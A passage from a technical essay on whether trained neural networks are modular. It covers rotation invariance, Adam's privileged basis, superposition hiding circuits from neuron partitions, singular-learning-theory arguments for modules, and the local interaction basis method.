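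The comparison with shuffled networks only partly helps. If every neuron in a layer has the same extra factor, the shuffled copies have it too. If the factors differ between neurons, some neurons in the trained network have only large input weights and others only small ones, and shuffling scatters these weights across the neurons. The comparison then partly measures this unevenness. Ordinary training does not directly minimize the n-cut, so the distortion is probably much milder than in the example. The simplest check would be to rescale the trained networks to a common convention and measure them again.

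### The case for ignoring these changes

A score of how a network's computation is organised should be invariant to rotations that don't change what the network computes. If such a rotation changes the score, the score must also be measuring something else, such as chance features of the starting weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a further reason, which is that removing this freedom can make structure easier to see. They consider fully connected ReLU networks where the freedom comes either from synchronised neurons or from activations that don't span all of a layer's dimensions, so that some weights can change without changing the network's output on the data. They measure a network's degeneracy by counting the free parameters of these two kinds, and show that one can choose coordinates in which each free parameter means at least one fewer pair of interacting units in neighbouring layers.

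For synchronised neurons, the construction multiplies the group's activations by the inverse of the group's block of input weights. This turns the block into an identity matrix, so each new coordinate depends on only one of the units the block covers. Applying this to the two chains mixed by C restores the original chains and a Q of 0.5. The result guarantees a minimum number of missing interactions, but it does not guarantee modules, because the remaining interactions could still connect everything. Bushnaq and colleagues call the procedure cumbersome when the dependencies are only approximate. For practical use, they propose a different basis, which stays essentially the same under any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates.

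A measure of internal organisation can also be invariant to too many changes. If it were invariant to every change that preserves the function, it would depend only on the function and not on how the network computes it. It couldn't distinguish the network from the first section that averages two identical copies from a single copy, or a lookup table from an adding procedure that gives the same answers. We want it to distinguish these cases, so it should be invariant to changes of coordinates but not to changes of method, though it's not always obvious which kind a given change is.

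### Trained weights are not arbitrary

The counterargument to invariance is that a trained network's weights aren't a random choice among the settings that give the same function. If training tends to produce some coordinates rather than others, those coordinates may be informative, and an invariant measure discards that information.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is the easiest influence to analyse. In the two-chain example, scaling a hidden unit by c changes its contribution to the penalty from 2 to c² + 1/c². At c = 10 this is about 100, so weight decay pushes strongly towards the balanced version and offers some protection against the scaling problem.

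A penalty on squared weights does not rule out rotations, because rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. The separate chains and the tangled version therefore have the same penalty. For two linear layers, minimizing this penalty for a given function determines everything about the middle layer except a rotation. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is lower for the separate chains, at 4 compared with 5.7. But in the experiments described earlier, L1 did not reliably make trained networks more clusterable than their shuffles, so this difference may not matter much in practice.

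The choice of coordinates can affect training, depending on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. It doesn't matter under plain gradient descent, because if we rotate the starting weights without changing the function, the updates rotate in the same way and the network computes the same function at every step. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to set the size of that weight's steps. Squaring the coordinates of a rotated vector is not the same as rotating the squares, so Adam's path depends on the coordinates. Adam is unaffected only by changes that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

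Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Both members of a pair started with the same function and received the same data in the same order, but one had its W_Q and W_K matrices rotated within each head. For comparison, Singh trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation about the size of rounding error. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rotated pairs drifted apart no more than the perturbed ones. Under Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of the perturbed pairs. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. A version of Adam with one step size for all weights kept the rotated pairs together, so Adam's separate step sizes cause the drift.

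Rotating W_Q and W_K cannot change their product, so the two networks had learned different attention patterns rather than the same patterns in different coordinates. A change that leaves a trained network's function the same may therefore have an effect if it is made before training. The experiment shows that the choice of axes affects the result of training, but it doesn't show that Adam aligns features with the axes.

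The residual stream provides more direct evidence. Earlier work had found that its coordinates are more likely than random directions to encode information, contrary to theoretical predictions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam's separate step sizes, and confidently ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A later forum post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reproduced the effect in a language model with 12 million parameters and found that it disappeared when SGD replaced Adam.

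Two studies from 2024 rotated the coordinates in which Adam takes its steps. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse after the rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that transformers trained worse, most noticeably when the W_V matrices were rotated. ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained about as well as before. The ordinary weight coordinates therefore seem to suit Adam in transformers, though this may not hold for every architecture. These rotations can mix any weights with any others, so most of them would change a trained network's function if applied to its weights.

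Even so, the coordinates aren't consistent from one training run to the next. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy's residual stream reconstructed another's less accurately than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the original. The fitted rotations were about as far from no rotation as random rotations would be. A random reordering of the coordinates would be almost as far, so the distance alone doesn't prove that the individual coordinates are meaningless. However, McCann also found that the rotations' eigenvalues matched those of random rotations. If Adam does give some coordinates a special role, they may well be different coordinates in each run.

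The reply is therefore a reason to look at the trained coordinates, but not to trust a score just because it came from them. Adam could make a coordinate unusual without making it correspond to a feature or a module. One check is to apply random changes to the weights that preserve the function and score the network again. If Q drops sharply, the apparent modules depend on the trained coordinates and need separate evidence from interventions.

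## How superposition hides modules from a partition of neurons

Superposition, unlike a rotation, can mix modules in a way that no change of coordinates undoes, because a layer may take part in more separate computations than it has dimensions. A network that does several independent jobs can therefore appear to have no separate modules when researchers cluster its neurons.

### Six circuits on four neurons

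Suppose a network does six independent jobs with a layer of four neurons, A, B, C and D. We call the units and weights that do one job a circuit. Four neurons form six pairs, and each circuit uses a different pair. An active circuit adds 1 to each of its two neurons, and an inactive one adds nothing. To read a circuit's result, we average its two neurons and count the circuit as active if the average is above ½.

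If only circuit AB is active, neurons A and B have activation 1 and the other two have 0. The readout for AB is then 1. AC, AD, BC and BD each share one neuron with AB, so their readouts are exactly ½, which is not above the threshold. The readout for CD is 0. The same pattern holds when any of the other five circuits is active alone.

Now we look for modules by joining two neurons whenever they serve the same circuit. Every pair of neurons shares exactly one circuit, so the graph has six edges of equal strength and looks the same from every neuron. Up to relabelling, there are only five ways to partition it:

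| Sizes of the groups | Share of edges inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/2 | 5/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1/6 | 3/8 | −5/24 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

No partition scores above zero, so the best description of these neurons is one undivided group.

If we use the circuits as units instead, each circuit has its own node between its input and its output, and the graph is six separate chains. Each chain has a sixth of the edge weight and a sixth of the edge ends, so it adds 1/6 − 1/36 to Q. The total is 5/6, the highest possible for six groups.

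A different neuron graph can have the opposite problem and appear modular when its groups don't match the circuits. Suppose we add the six inputs as nodes and connect each one to the two neurons of its circuit. We can then divide the nodes into three groups: A and B with the input of AB, C with the inputs of AC and BC, and D with the remaining three inputs. This partition has a Q of about 0.25, which looks like weak modularity, but it splits the neurons of five of the six circuits between groups.

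The scheme works only when one circuit is active at a time. If AB and CD are both active, all four neurons have activation 1 and every circuit appears active.

### Storing many small networks in one large one

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel described how to do something similar with circuits that are small neural networks, each with several layers and computing an arbitrary function. Part of their mathematics was wrong, and a corrected version followed in 2025. The corrected construction is easier to explain, and the six-circuit example is a tiny case of it.

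Suppose there are T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and a large network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits can't all have d neurons of their own. At most z circuits are active on any input.

The construction divides each layer of the large network into d blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and putting them in different blocks keeps them from sharing neurons of the large network. Within its block, each circuit neuron is copied onto a set of S neurons, chosen so that any two sets share at most one neuron.

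This rule limits how many circuits fit. A set of S neurons contains S(S − 1)/2 pairs, and no two sets may contain the same pair, so the number of circuits is at most

(D/d)(D/d − 1) / (S(S − 1)).

For a block of four neurons and two copies of each circuit neuron, the limit is six, which is the example above.

The weights of the large network between two layers are then a sum over circuits:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

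For each circuit, U averages the S copies to read the circuit's activations, w applies the circuit's weights, and E writes the results onto the circuit's copies in the next layer. A single matrix holds the sum of all the circuits' weights. The construction reassigns neurons to circuits at every layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same other circuits.

Sharing neurons causes noise. When an active circuit shares a neuron with an inactive one, 1/S of the active circuit's activation leaks into the inactive circuit's reading (the ½ in the example). Averaged over all circuits, z active circuits cause an error of about √(zd/D) in an inactive circuit's reading, which is small if the network is wide and few circuits are active.

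The noise causes a bigger problem in the next layer. An inactive circuit has no activations of its own, but its weights are still in the matrix, so they process the noise that has leaked in and pass it on to other circuits, including the active ones. If nothing stopped this, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) at every layer, which is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network.

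ReLU can stop most of it. The construction requires each inactive circuit to ignore small disturbances, so that its neurons receive a negative number and ReLU sets them to zero. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits then blocks the noise. But a neuron that serves an active circuit has to let the signal through, and it lets noise through with it. This is why only a few circuits can be active at once, and why each of them can use only a small share of the neurons. From the second layer on, the remaining error on an active circuit at layer l is about

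√((l − 1) z T d²/D²).

For this to be small, Td² has to be well below D². A layer of one circuit has d² weights and a layer of the large network has D², so the limit on the number of circuits comes from the number of parameters. If every circuit has to work on every input, T can be at most about

D²/(z²d²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the network quadruples this number. There is an intuitive reason for it, which is that the large network's weights have to specify what every circuit does. Merely storing features doesn't have this cost, and the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

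The 2024 version spread circuits over random directions and random neurons. Its noise estimate was right for a single layer, but the errors would have grown too fast over several layers. The conclusion that capacity follows the parameter count still holds after the correction, but the estimate of T is now inversely proportional to the square of the number of active circuits, rather than to the number itself.

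### A test with rotations

The researchers behind the correction later tested it by writing the weights of a large network by hand. Each circuit held a vector in the plane and an on/off switch. At every layer, a circuit that was on rotated its vector by a fixed angle, and a circuit that was off produced zero. This takes four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the switch. (The switch needs two so that it can apply a step function, because with a single ReLU small errors would double at every layer.)

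The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough to give 250 such circuits their own neurons. The researchers fitted in 557 circuits, with six copies of each circuit neuron, so an average neuron served about 13 circuits. The construction assumed that the weights of different circuits were uncorrelated, but these circuits all had the same switch, so the researchers had to adjust the construction first.

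It worked for a few layers. The average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations with one circuit active, and for the first three with up to three active. The worst circuits failed sooner. All 557 circuits did better than this guess for two rotations when one circuit was active and for one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

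The theory predicted that the mean squared error would grow linearly with depth, but it grew faster. Once the noise was large enough to turn on switches that should have been off, more neurons became active and let in more noise, a feedback loop described as a "seizure".

The calculations work when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For 1,000 neurons and four-neuron circuits, that means fewer than 250 circuits, the number that would fit without sharing, so the quadratic scaling may be of little use at this width even if it is correct. The test with 557 circuits was at about 0.009, above the threshold. If the same threshold applies to wider networks, a layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 of these circuits, ten times as many as without sharing, but nobody has tested this. Extra layers that only clean up noise might also help, and there are more efficient ways to implement these particular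 rotations.

### What the bounds say

The theory is better developed for a simpler task. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that receives m on/off inputs and has to compute, for every pair, whether both are on. One ReLU neuron can do this for one pair by adding the two inputs and subtracting 1, so the obvious solution needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, one for each pair.

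Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and makes it fire when at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives the result for that pair. Other inputs that are on cause errors, but if only a few are on at a time, the average keeps the error below a chosen limit ε. The number of neurons needed grows like log⁸m/ε², far more slowly than the number of pairs.

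This saves neurons only in enormous networks. As Shi and colleagues point out, log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million inputs, with logarithms to base 2. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring its unknown constant factor, while using one neuron for each pair would take 500 billion. The result shows how the number of neurons grows, but not whether a network of realistic size would save any.

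Adler and Shavit proved lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of problems, computing n features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons and n log n parameters. In the proof, a design must be able to produce n outputs in any order, so its parameters have to specify which of the n! orders it uses, and that takes about n log n bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of n log n weights. With a fixed number of layers, the number of weights is proportional to the square of the width, so the width must be at least about √(n log n). Shi and colleagues note that the bound applies to designs that must handle the whole family of tasks, so a particular function may need fewer neurons.

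The bound and the circuit construction both imply that parameters are the scarce resource. The bound still allows a lot of superposition, since two layers of a hundred neurons have about 10,000 weights between them. But none of these results shows that training will find such a solution, or that a network uses the answers it could in principle provide. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already makes the answer for every pair readable. Being able to read a function from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network has a circuit for it.

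### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The best-known test case is a small network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs that are mostly zero, and it must output the ReLU of each input. The naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

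Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation, which first appeared in a forum post in June 2025. The original network also had a residual connection, which carried the inputs to the output along random directions that overlapped slightly. A little of every input therefore leaked into the other outputs. The hidden layer had to correct for this as well as compute the ReLUs, so it was really learning

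ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. Stronger mixing also gave a larger advantage, up to a point. They did not fully work out how the network exploits the mixing, and Shi and colleagues note that the results come from single runs. But the control without mixing is convincing, because real computation in superposition should have survived it.

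Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got the opposite result after removing the residual connection and changing how training penalises errors. (Heimersheim had also supervised the earlier work.) With the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the network's.

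The fourth power matters because it penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. One error of 1 adds as much to a squared loss as four errors of ½, but four times as much to a fourth-power loss. This makes ignoring half of the inputs a bad strategy. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To check that the sets identify the inputs, they moved one input's activations to another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the largest output switched to the one for the second input. The outputs are about a fifth too small, which reduces the leakage into outputs that should be zero.

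These two solutions show that a neuron graph can be misleading. In the naive solution, each neuron belongs to a separate chain, so Q is 0.98. In the shared solution, the sets of neurons contain about 1,250 pairs in total, counting repeats. The 50 neurons form 1,225 distinct pairs, so an average pair shares about one input, much as in the six-circuit example. A partition of these neurons would probably score far lower, even though the task is the same and the network now does all 100 parts of it.

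Another small network spreads its computation even more widely across neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained it on the task of Hänni and colleagues, with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 4,950 pairs of inputs. The network learned a dense solution instead of their sparse one. Every neuron received every input, with a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every output.

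For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to which of the two weights they have for each input. Adding the outputs of neurons whose weights match and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights differ, with suitable scaling, gives 1 if both inputs are on and roughly 0 otherwise. The network used this solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. When ten or more inputs were on at once, it began to shift to cruder solutions.

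The claim that each circuit must use only a small share of the neurons concerns networks with several layers, where noise from one layer disturbs the next. Newgas's network has a single layer of ReLU neurons, so its widely spread circuits need not contradict that claim. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind the corrected construction also found that one-layer networks spread circuits widely. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network, each circuit used only a few neurons.

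So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in small networks with artificial tasks. It is much less clear whether language models compute this way. They are trained with neither the squared error nor its fourth power, and their circuits may not be independent. The researchers who ran the rotation test speculate that models such as GPT-2 don't have many more independent circuits than neurons. For example, the questions "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" and "What is the capital of France?" have the same answer, so one circuit could serve both.

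Some evidence points the other way. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have reported signs that large language models correct errors in specific features when someone perturbs their activations. Deep constructions need something like this error correction to control noise, but a model could resist small disturbances for other reasons.

### Interpreting a low score

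A low neuron-level score does mean that groups of neurons are poor units for studying the network one piece at a time. In the six-circuit example, switching off neurons A and B to remove circuit AB also breaks AC, AD, BC and BD, because each loses one of its two neurons and can no longer read above ½. Only CD still works. Switching off neurons therefore can't remove one job without affecting others, whatever the network's other units look like.

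We can't tell from Q whether the computation has separate parts. Q is zero for the six circuits, but it would also be zero if the four neurons did one indivisible job that involved every pair equally. A rotation can also make Q zero. A better clustering algorithm wouldn't help, because the table already contains every possible partition.

Superposition is not a valid explanation for every low score. It applies only when a layer takes part in more computations than it has neurons and few of those computations are active on the same input. If many were active together, they would interfere too much to be called independent. Even when few are active, they are only approximately separate, because some noise always leaks between circuits that share neurons.

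Nobody has shown that these conditions hold in the image classifiers that Filan and colleagues clustered, so their modest scores could mean that the networks aren't very modular. Superposition is more plausible in language models, which have to handle far more information that is rarely used, but it is still unproven. A low score for a language model is weak evidence against modules until someone finds and scores the units that the model actually computes with.

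## Why trained networks were expected to have modules

Biologists have two common explanations for modules in living things. One is that connections take resources to build and maintain. The other is that when an environment changes one piece at a time, an organism copes better if it can change one part without disturbing the rest. Neither explanation easily applies to a network that trains on one fixed task with no direct penalty for connections. In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a different reason to expect modules in networks, based on the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

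### The search for a definition

Some early forum posts on selection for modularity argued that nobody had a satisfactory definition of modularity. Their writers wanted a theorem about when training produces modules, and they doubted that Q or the normalised cut could lead to one. Both scores were developed for graphs in general and measure weights rather than what passes between neurons. The scores also count neurons that never fire, and the usual graph ignores the biases that can decide whether a neuron fires.

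The posts turned to information theory instead. Mutual information, the number of bits that one part of a network reveals about another, is an obvious measure of communication between them, but it also counts information they share without communicating. Suppose an input A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two parts, B and C, both copy it. B and C then share one bit even though B sends nothing to C. Similarly, separate modules that count ducks and shadows would share a lot of information if ducks cast many of the shadows.

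Subtracting the information that B and C both share with the input doesn't help, because the input determines everything inside the network. The result is zero even when C gets its value entirely from B. The posts therefore suggested intervening on B by drawing its value at random from its usual distribution, independently of the input, and measuring how much information C then carries about B. In the example, this gives zero bits if C copies A and one bit if C copies B. The proposal rested on intuition and a thought experiment about coin tosses, and it measured a single connection rather than a whole partition.

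Bushnaq and colleagues started with the kind of solution that training should favour and derived a measure of modularity from it.

### Counting the parameters that matter

A network is degenerate if its parameters can change without changing what it computes on the data. Suppose three activations in a layer always add up to zero. A neuron in the next layer can then add the same amount to its weights for all three, and the sum it receives stays the same. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, each can do this independently, which gives 1,000 free directions in parameter space. (Synchronised neurons are another source of free directions.)

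Counting free directions is not always enough, because the loss can also rise very slowly in some directions. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in degenerate models, measures volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. If there is one parameter and the loss is w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so V is 2√ε. With N such parameters, V is proportional to ε to the power N/2. In general, leaving out logarithmic factors, V shrinks like

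ε^λ

as ε goes to zero, and λ is called the local learning coefficient. (The learning coefficient of the whole problem, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains, is the smallest local one among the best solutions.)

The effective parameter count is 2λ. A parameter w that contributes w² to the loss adds ½ to λ, so it counts as one parameter. A parameter that contributes w⁴ counts as half, and one that has no effect on the loss counts as zero.

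Bushnaq and colleagues adapted this theory in two ways. First, they replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network, because two networks can have the same training loss but make different mistakes. This also makes the trained network an exact minimum, even if training stopped early. Second, they kept ε at a fixed size, called the loss cutoff, so that smaller differences count as noise.

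The count can depend heavily on the cutoff. If the loss is 0.0001w² + w⁴, the fourth-power term dominates at a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, so w counts as half a parameter, but the squared term dominates at 10⁻¹², so w counts as one. Bushnaq and colleagues did not settle on a cutoff, but suggested that variation between networks trained from different random seeds might be a reasonable guide.

### Why training should favour free directions

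The argument's first premise is that training favours solutions with a low effective parameter count. The theory supports this for Bayesian learning, which starts with probability spread over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. After n data points, most of the probability lies on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with more volume within that range of loss gets more probability. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by λ.

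With a million data points, a solution with one fewer effective parameter is about √1,000,000, or 1,000, times as probable, other things equal.

But networks learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path through parameter space and need not end where most of the volume is. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on an analogy between the two kinds of learning. They acknowledge that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks may never reach.

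### Free directions that interfere

Free directions reduce the effective parameter count most when moving along one leaves the others free. For example, if a model has three parameters and its loss is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ are both free, and changing one leaves the other free. The settings with zero loss therefore form a plane, and the effective parameter count is one, two fewer than the actual count.

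Now take two parameters with the loss w₁²w₂², starting from zero. Either parameter can change alone at no cost, so there are again two free directions. But once w₁ has moved, changing w₂ raises the loss. The settings with zero loss form a cross rather than a plane. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

As ε shrinks, √ε matters much more than the logarithm, so the effective parameter count is one. The two free directions together reduce the count by only one.

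*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows with a small example that redundancy can produce this kind of loss. The output is a + b − ab, and both parameters start at 1. Changing either one alone leaves the output at 1 because the other backs it up, but setting both to zero makes the output 0. If w₁ and w₂ are the changes from 1, the output is 1 − w₁w₂ and the squared error is w₁²w₂².

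### Why separate modules keep their freedom

Suppose a network consists of two modules with separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them. Its behavioural loss is then the sum of the two modules' losses. This sum has no terms, such as w₁²w₂², that combine parameters from both modules, so moving along a free direction in one module never blocks a free direction in the other.

The effective parameter counts of separate modules therefore add up. If two modules each have 1,000 parameters but an effective count of 700, the network's effective count is 1,400. If the modules interacted, some of their 600 free directions could interfere with one another, and the count could be higher. So if training favours low effective parameter counts, and separation keeps free directions from interfering, training should favour modular solutions, other things equal.

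Useful modules usually have to exchange some information. If a second module takes a few variables from the first as input, a free direction in the first module may disturb the second unless it leaves all of these variables unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues count only the free directions that leave them unchanged, by adding a penalty to the first module's loss for any change in the shared variables. Each shared variable adds a constraint, so two modules that share one variable should lose less freedom than two that share fifty.

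### Weighing the connections between modules

Some connections are too weak to matter. Suppose the second module reads a variable v through a connection of strength w, and v is scaled so that its normal size is about 1. If v shifts by δ, the loss rises by about w²δ². This stays below the cutoff as long as

δ² < ε/w².

If w is 1, δ² has to stay below ε. If w is only √ε, v can shift by as much as its normal size, so the connection hardly constrains the first module. Any connection of strength √ε or less therefore counts as zero.

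For stronger connections, suppose that a connection of strength 1 removes g degrees of freedom, which means that it multiplies the volume of low-loss settings by ε^(g/2). A connection of strength w has the looser tolerance ε/w², so it multiplies the volume by (ε/w²)^(g/2). Rewriting this as a power of ε gives the number of degrees of freedom that the connection removes:

g · log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε).

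The cost of a connection thus grows with the logarithm of its strength above the cutoff. If ε is 10⁻⁶, the smallest connection that counts is 10⁻³:

| Strength of connection | Strength divided by 10⁻³ | Cost compared with a connection of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2/3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic rule, two connections of 0.01 count as much as one of 0.1, and three of 0.01 count as much as one of 1. Q and the normalised cut add up the weights, so two connections of 0.01 count for only a fifth as much as one of 0.1. The logarithmic rule gives much more importance to the number of connections, so many weak connections can link two modules more strongly than a few strong ones.

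The rule also inherits the problem of choosing a cutoff, ε. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a connection of strength 0.01 counts as zero. If ε is 10⁻⁸, the same connection counts half as much as a connection of strength 1. The best partition of a network could therefore change with the cutoff.

The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same number of degrees of freedom at full strength. If two shared variables always change together, the second removes few degrees of freedom beyond those removed by the first. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rule a rough approximation and a starting guess. But it gives a reason for weighting connections in a particular way, which Q does not, and it can serve as the score in a clustering algorithm.

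### Gaps in the argument

The calculation holds fixed the parameters that link the modules. In a network with 200 neurons per layer and two equal modules, 20,000 of the 40,000 weights between neighbouring layers link different modules. With ten equal modules, 36,000 do. Letting these weights vary could add free directions, which might interfere with those inside the modules. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore did not conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts.

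They also admit that a real task may have no modular solution with low loss, or far more non-modular solutions than modular ones. In the second case, the non-modular solutions can take up more total volume even if the modular ones are more degenerate. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, one fewer effective parameter makes a solution's volume about 1,000 times as large, so 10,000 non-modular solutions would still have more total volume than one modular solution with one fewer effective parameter, other things equal.

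Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have lower effective parameter counts, but another example from Ji and colleagues suggests one, which is that interactions between parameters can create free directions as well as block them. In the example, two parameters u and v contribute to the same output, and the loss is (u + v)². Each counts as one parameter when the other is fixed, but together they still count as one, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If each had its own output, the loss would be u² + v² and the count would be two.

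This doesn't refute the argument, since a network with one output does a different job from a network with two, but it does make the "other things equal" condition hard to meet. Ji and colleagues also measured the effect in Pythia-1B, a language model. The estimated learning coefficient of the eight attention heads in the first layer together was 5.8% lower than the sum of the heads' separate estimates. The direction of this difference follows mathematically for any quadratic loss, so only its small size is informative.

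Superposition is a further difficulty because the argument assigns each direction in a layer to a single module, which is impossible when six circuits share four neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that an overcomplete basis might connect their framework to superposition, but they did not develop one.

### Later tests

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on very small networks. Each network had three on/off inputs, and each input added a striped pattern to a small image. The paper called a solution compositional if the neurons in the first hidden layer mostly responded to one pattern each, and fractured if they mixed the patterns. For every network size compared, the compositional solutions were flatter, meaning the loss had less total curvature around them.

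This agrees with the argument, but curvature is different from the effective parameter count. The loss 100w² is a hundred times as curved as w², yet w counts as one parameter in both. Rescaling weights also changes curvature without changing the function. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero whenever the weights a and b multiply to 1, but its total curvature is 4 when both are 1 and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1. Neurons that each respond to one pattern are also only loosely related to modules.

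Do and colleagues also report a less encouraging result. Networks with six neurons per layer found compositional solutions most often, and wider networks found them less and less often. They argue that this happens because the number of fractured solutions grows much faster with width than the number of compositional ones, which is the problem that Bushnaq and colleagues worried about. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only ten runs per network size, and the preprint labels the figure a placeholder for a larger experiment. The theory is also inconsistent, since they claim that nearly all low-loss solutions are compositional at the best network size, but the share in their table is about 0.3%.

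Ji and colleagues came closer to testing whether the shape of the loss reveals interactions in a language model. They studied the parts of Pythia-1B that help it match brackets, in 154 versions saved during training. For 43 pairs of these parts, they compared two measures of interaction. One came from the shape of the loss near the trained network. The other was the difference between the effect of removing both parts and the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The two measures were only weakly correlated over training, with median correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 on three sets of inputs, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. This is some evidence of a link, but it is too weak to justify drawing module boundaries from the loss alone.

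## Building the local interaction basis and its graph

The logarithmic rule weighs the connections between modules but does not specify which units they should join. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that also chooses the units. The method replaces the neurons of each layer with new coordinates, measures how strongly the coordinates in neighbouring layers influence one another, and searches the resulting graph for modules. The new coordinates form the local interaction basis (LIB). Each is a direction in the layer's activation space and a candidate feature.

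### From the last layer to the first

The method first adds a unit that always equals 1 to every layer. A neuron's bias then becomes an ordinary weight from this unit.

It works backwards through the network, because the units of each layer depend on those already chosen for the next. In the last layer, it only subtracts the average activations and rotates the axes to the principal components. These are perpendicular directions in order of variance: the activations vary most along the first, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Every earlier layer goes through eight steps:

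1. Subtract each neuron's average activation over the data.
2. Rotate the axes to the principal components.
3. Drop directions along which the activations have almost no variance.
4. Rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1.
5. For every input, calculate the Jacobian from these coordinates to the units of the next layer, and stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix.
6. Take the singular value decomposition of the stack. This gives perpendicular directions, called right singular vectors, in order of their total effect on the next layer. Rotate the axes to these directions.
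7. Drop directions whose singular value, which measures this effect, is almost zero.
8. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value, so that influential units have larger activations.

In symbols, the new activations are

f̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U (f − average of f).

U is the first rotation, and the diagonal of D holds the variances of the principal components. V is the second rotation, and Λ holds the squared singular values divided by the number of inputs. The stack of Jacobians can have millions of rows, but the method doesn't have to decompose it directly. It can get V and Λ from the average of JᵀJ over the inputs, where J is the Jacobian for one input. That average is a matrix only as wide as the layer.

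After the first four steps, known together as whitening, the Jacobian measures the effect of a change of typical size. Without them, it would measure the effect of raising an activation by 1, even if the activation never varies by more than 0.001. With whitening, a direction with tiny variance gets a small singular value unless the next layer is very sensitive to it. This is useful because step 3 removes little besides exact redundancy, since by default the code treats a variance as zero only below 10⁻¹⁵.

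### Untangling two mixed chains

The copying network whose two hidden units we mixed with C = (2 1; 1 2) shows why the method needs both rotations. Suppose the units are linear and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The hidden activations are then 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂.

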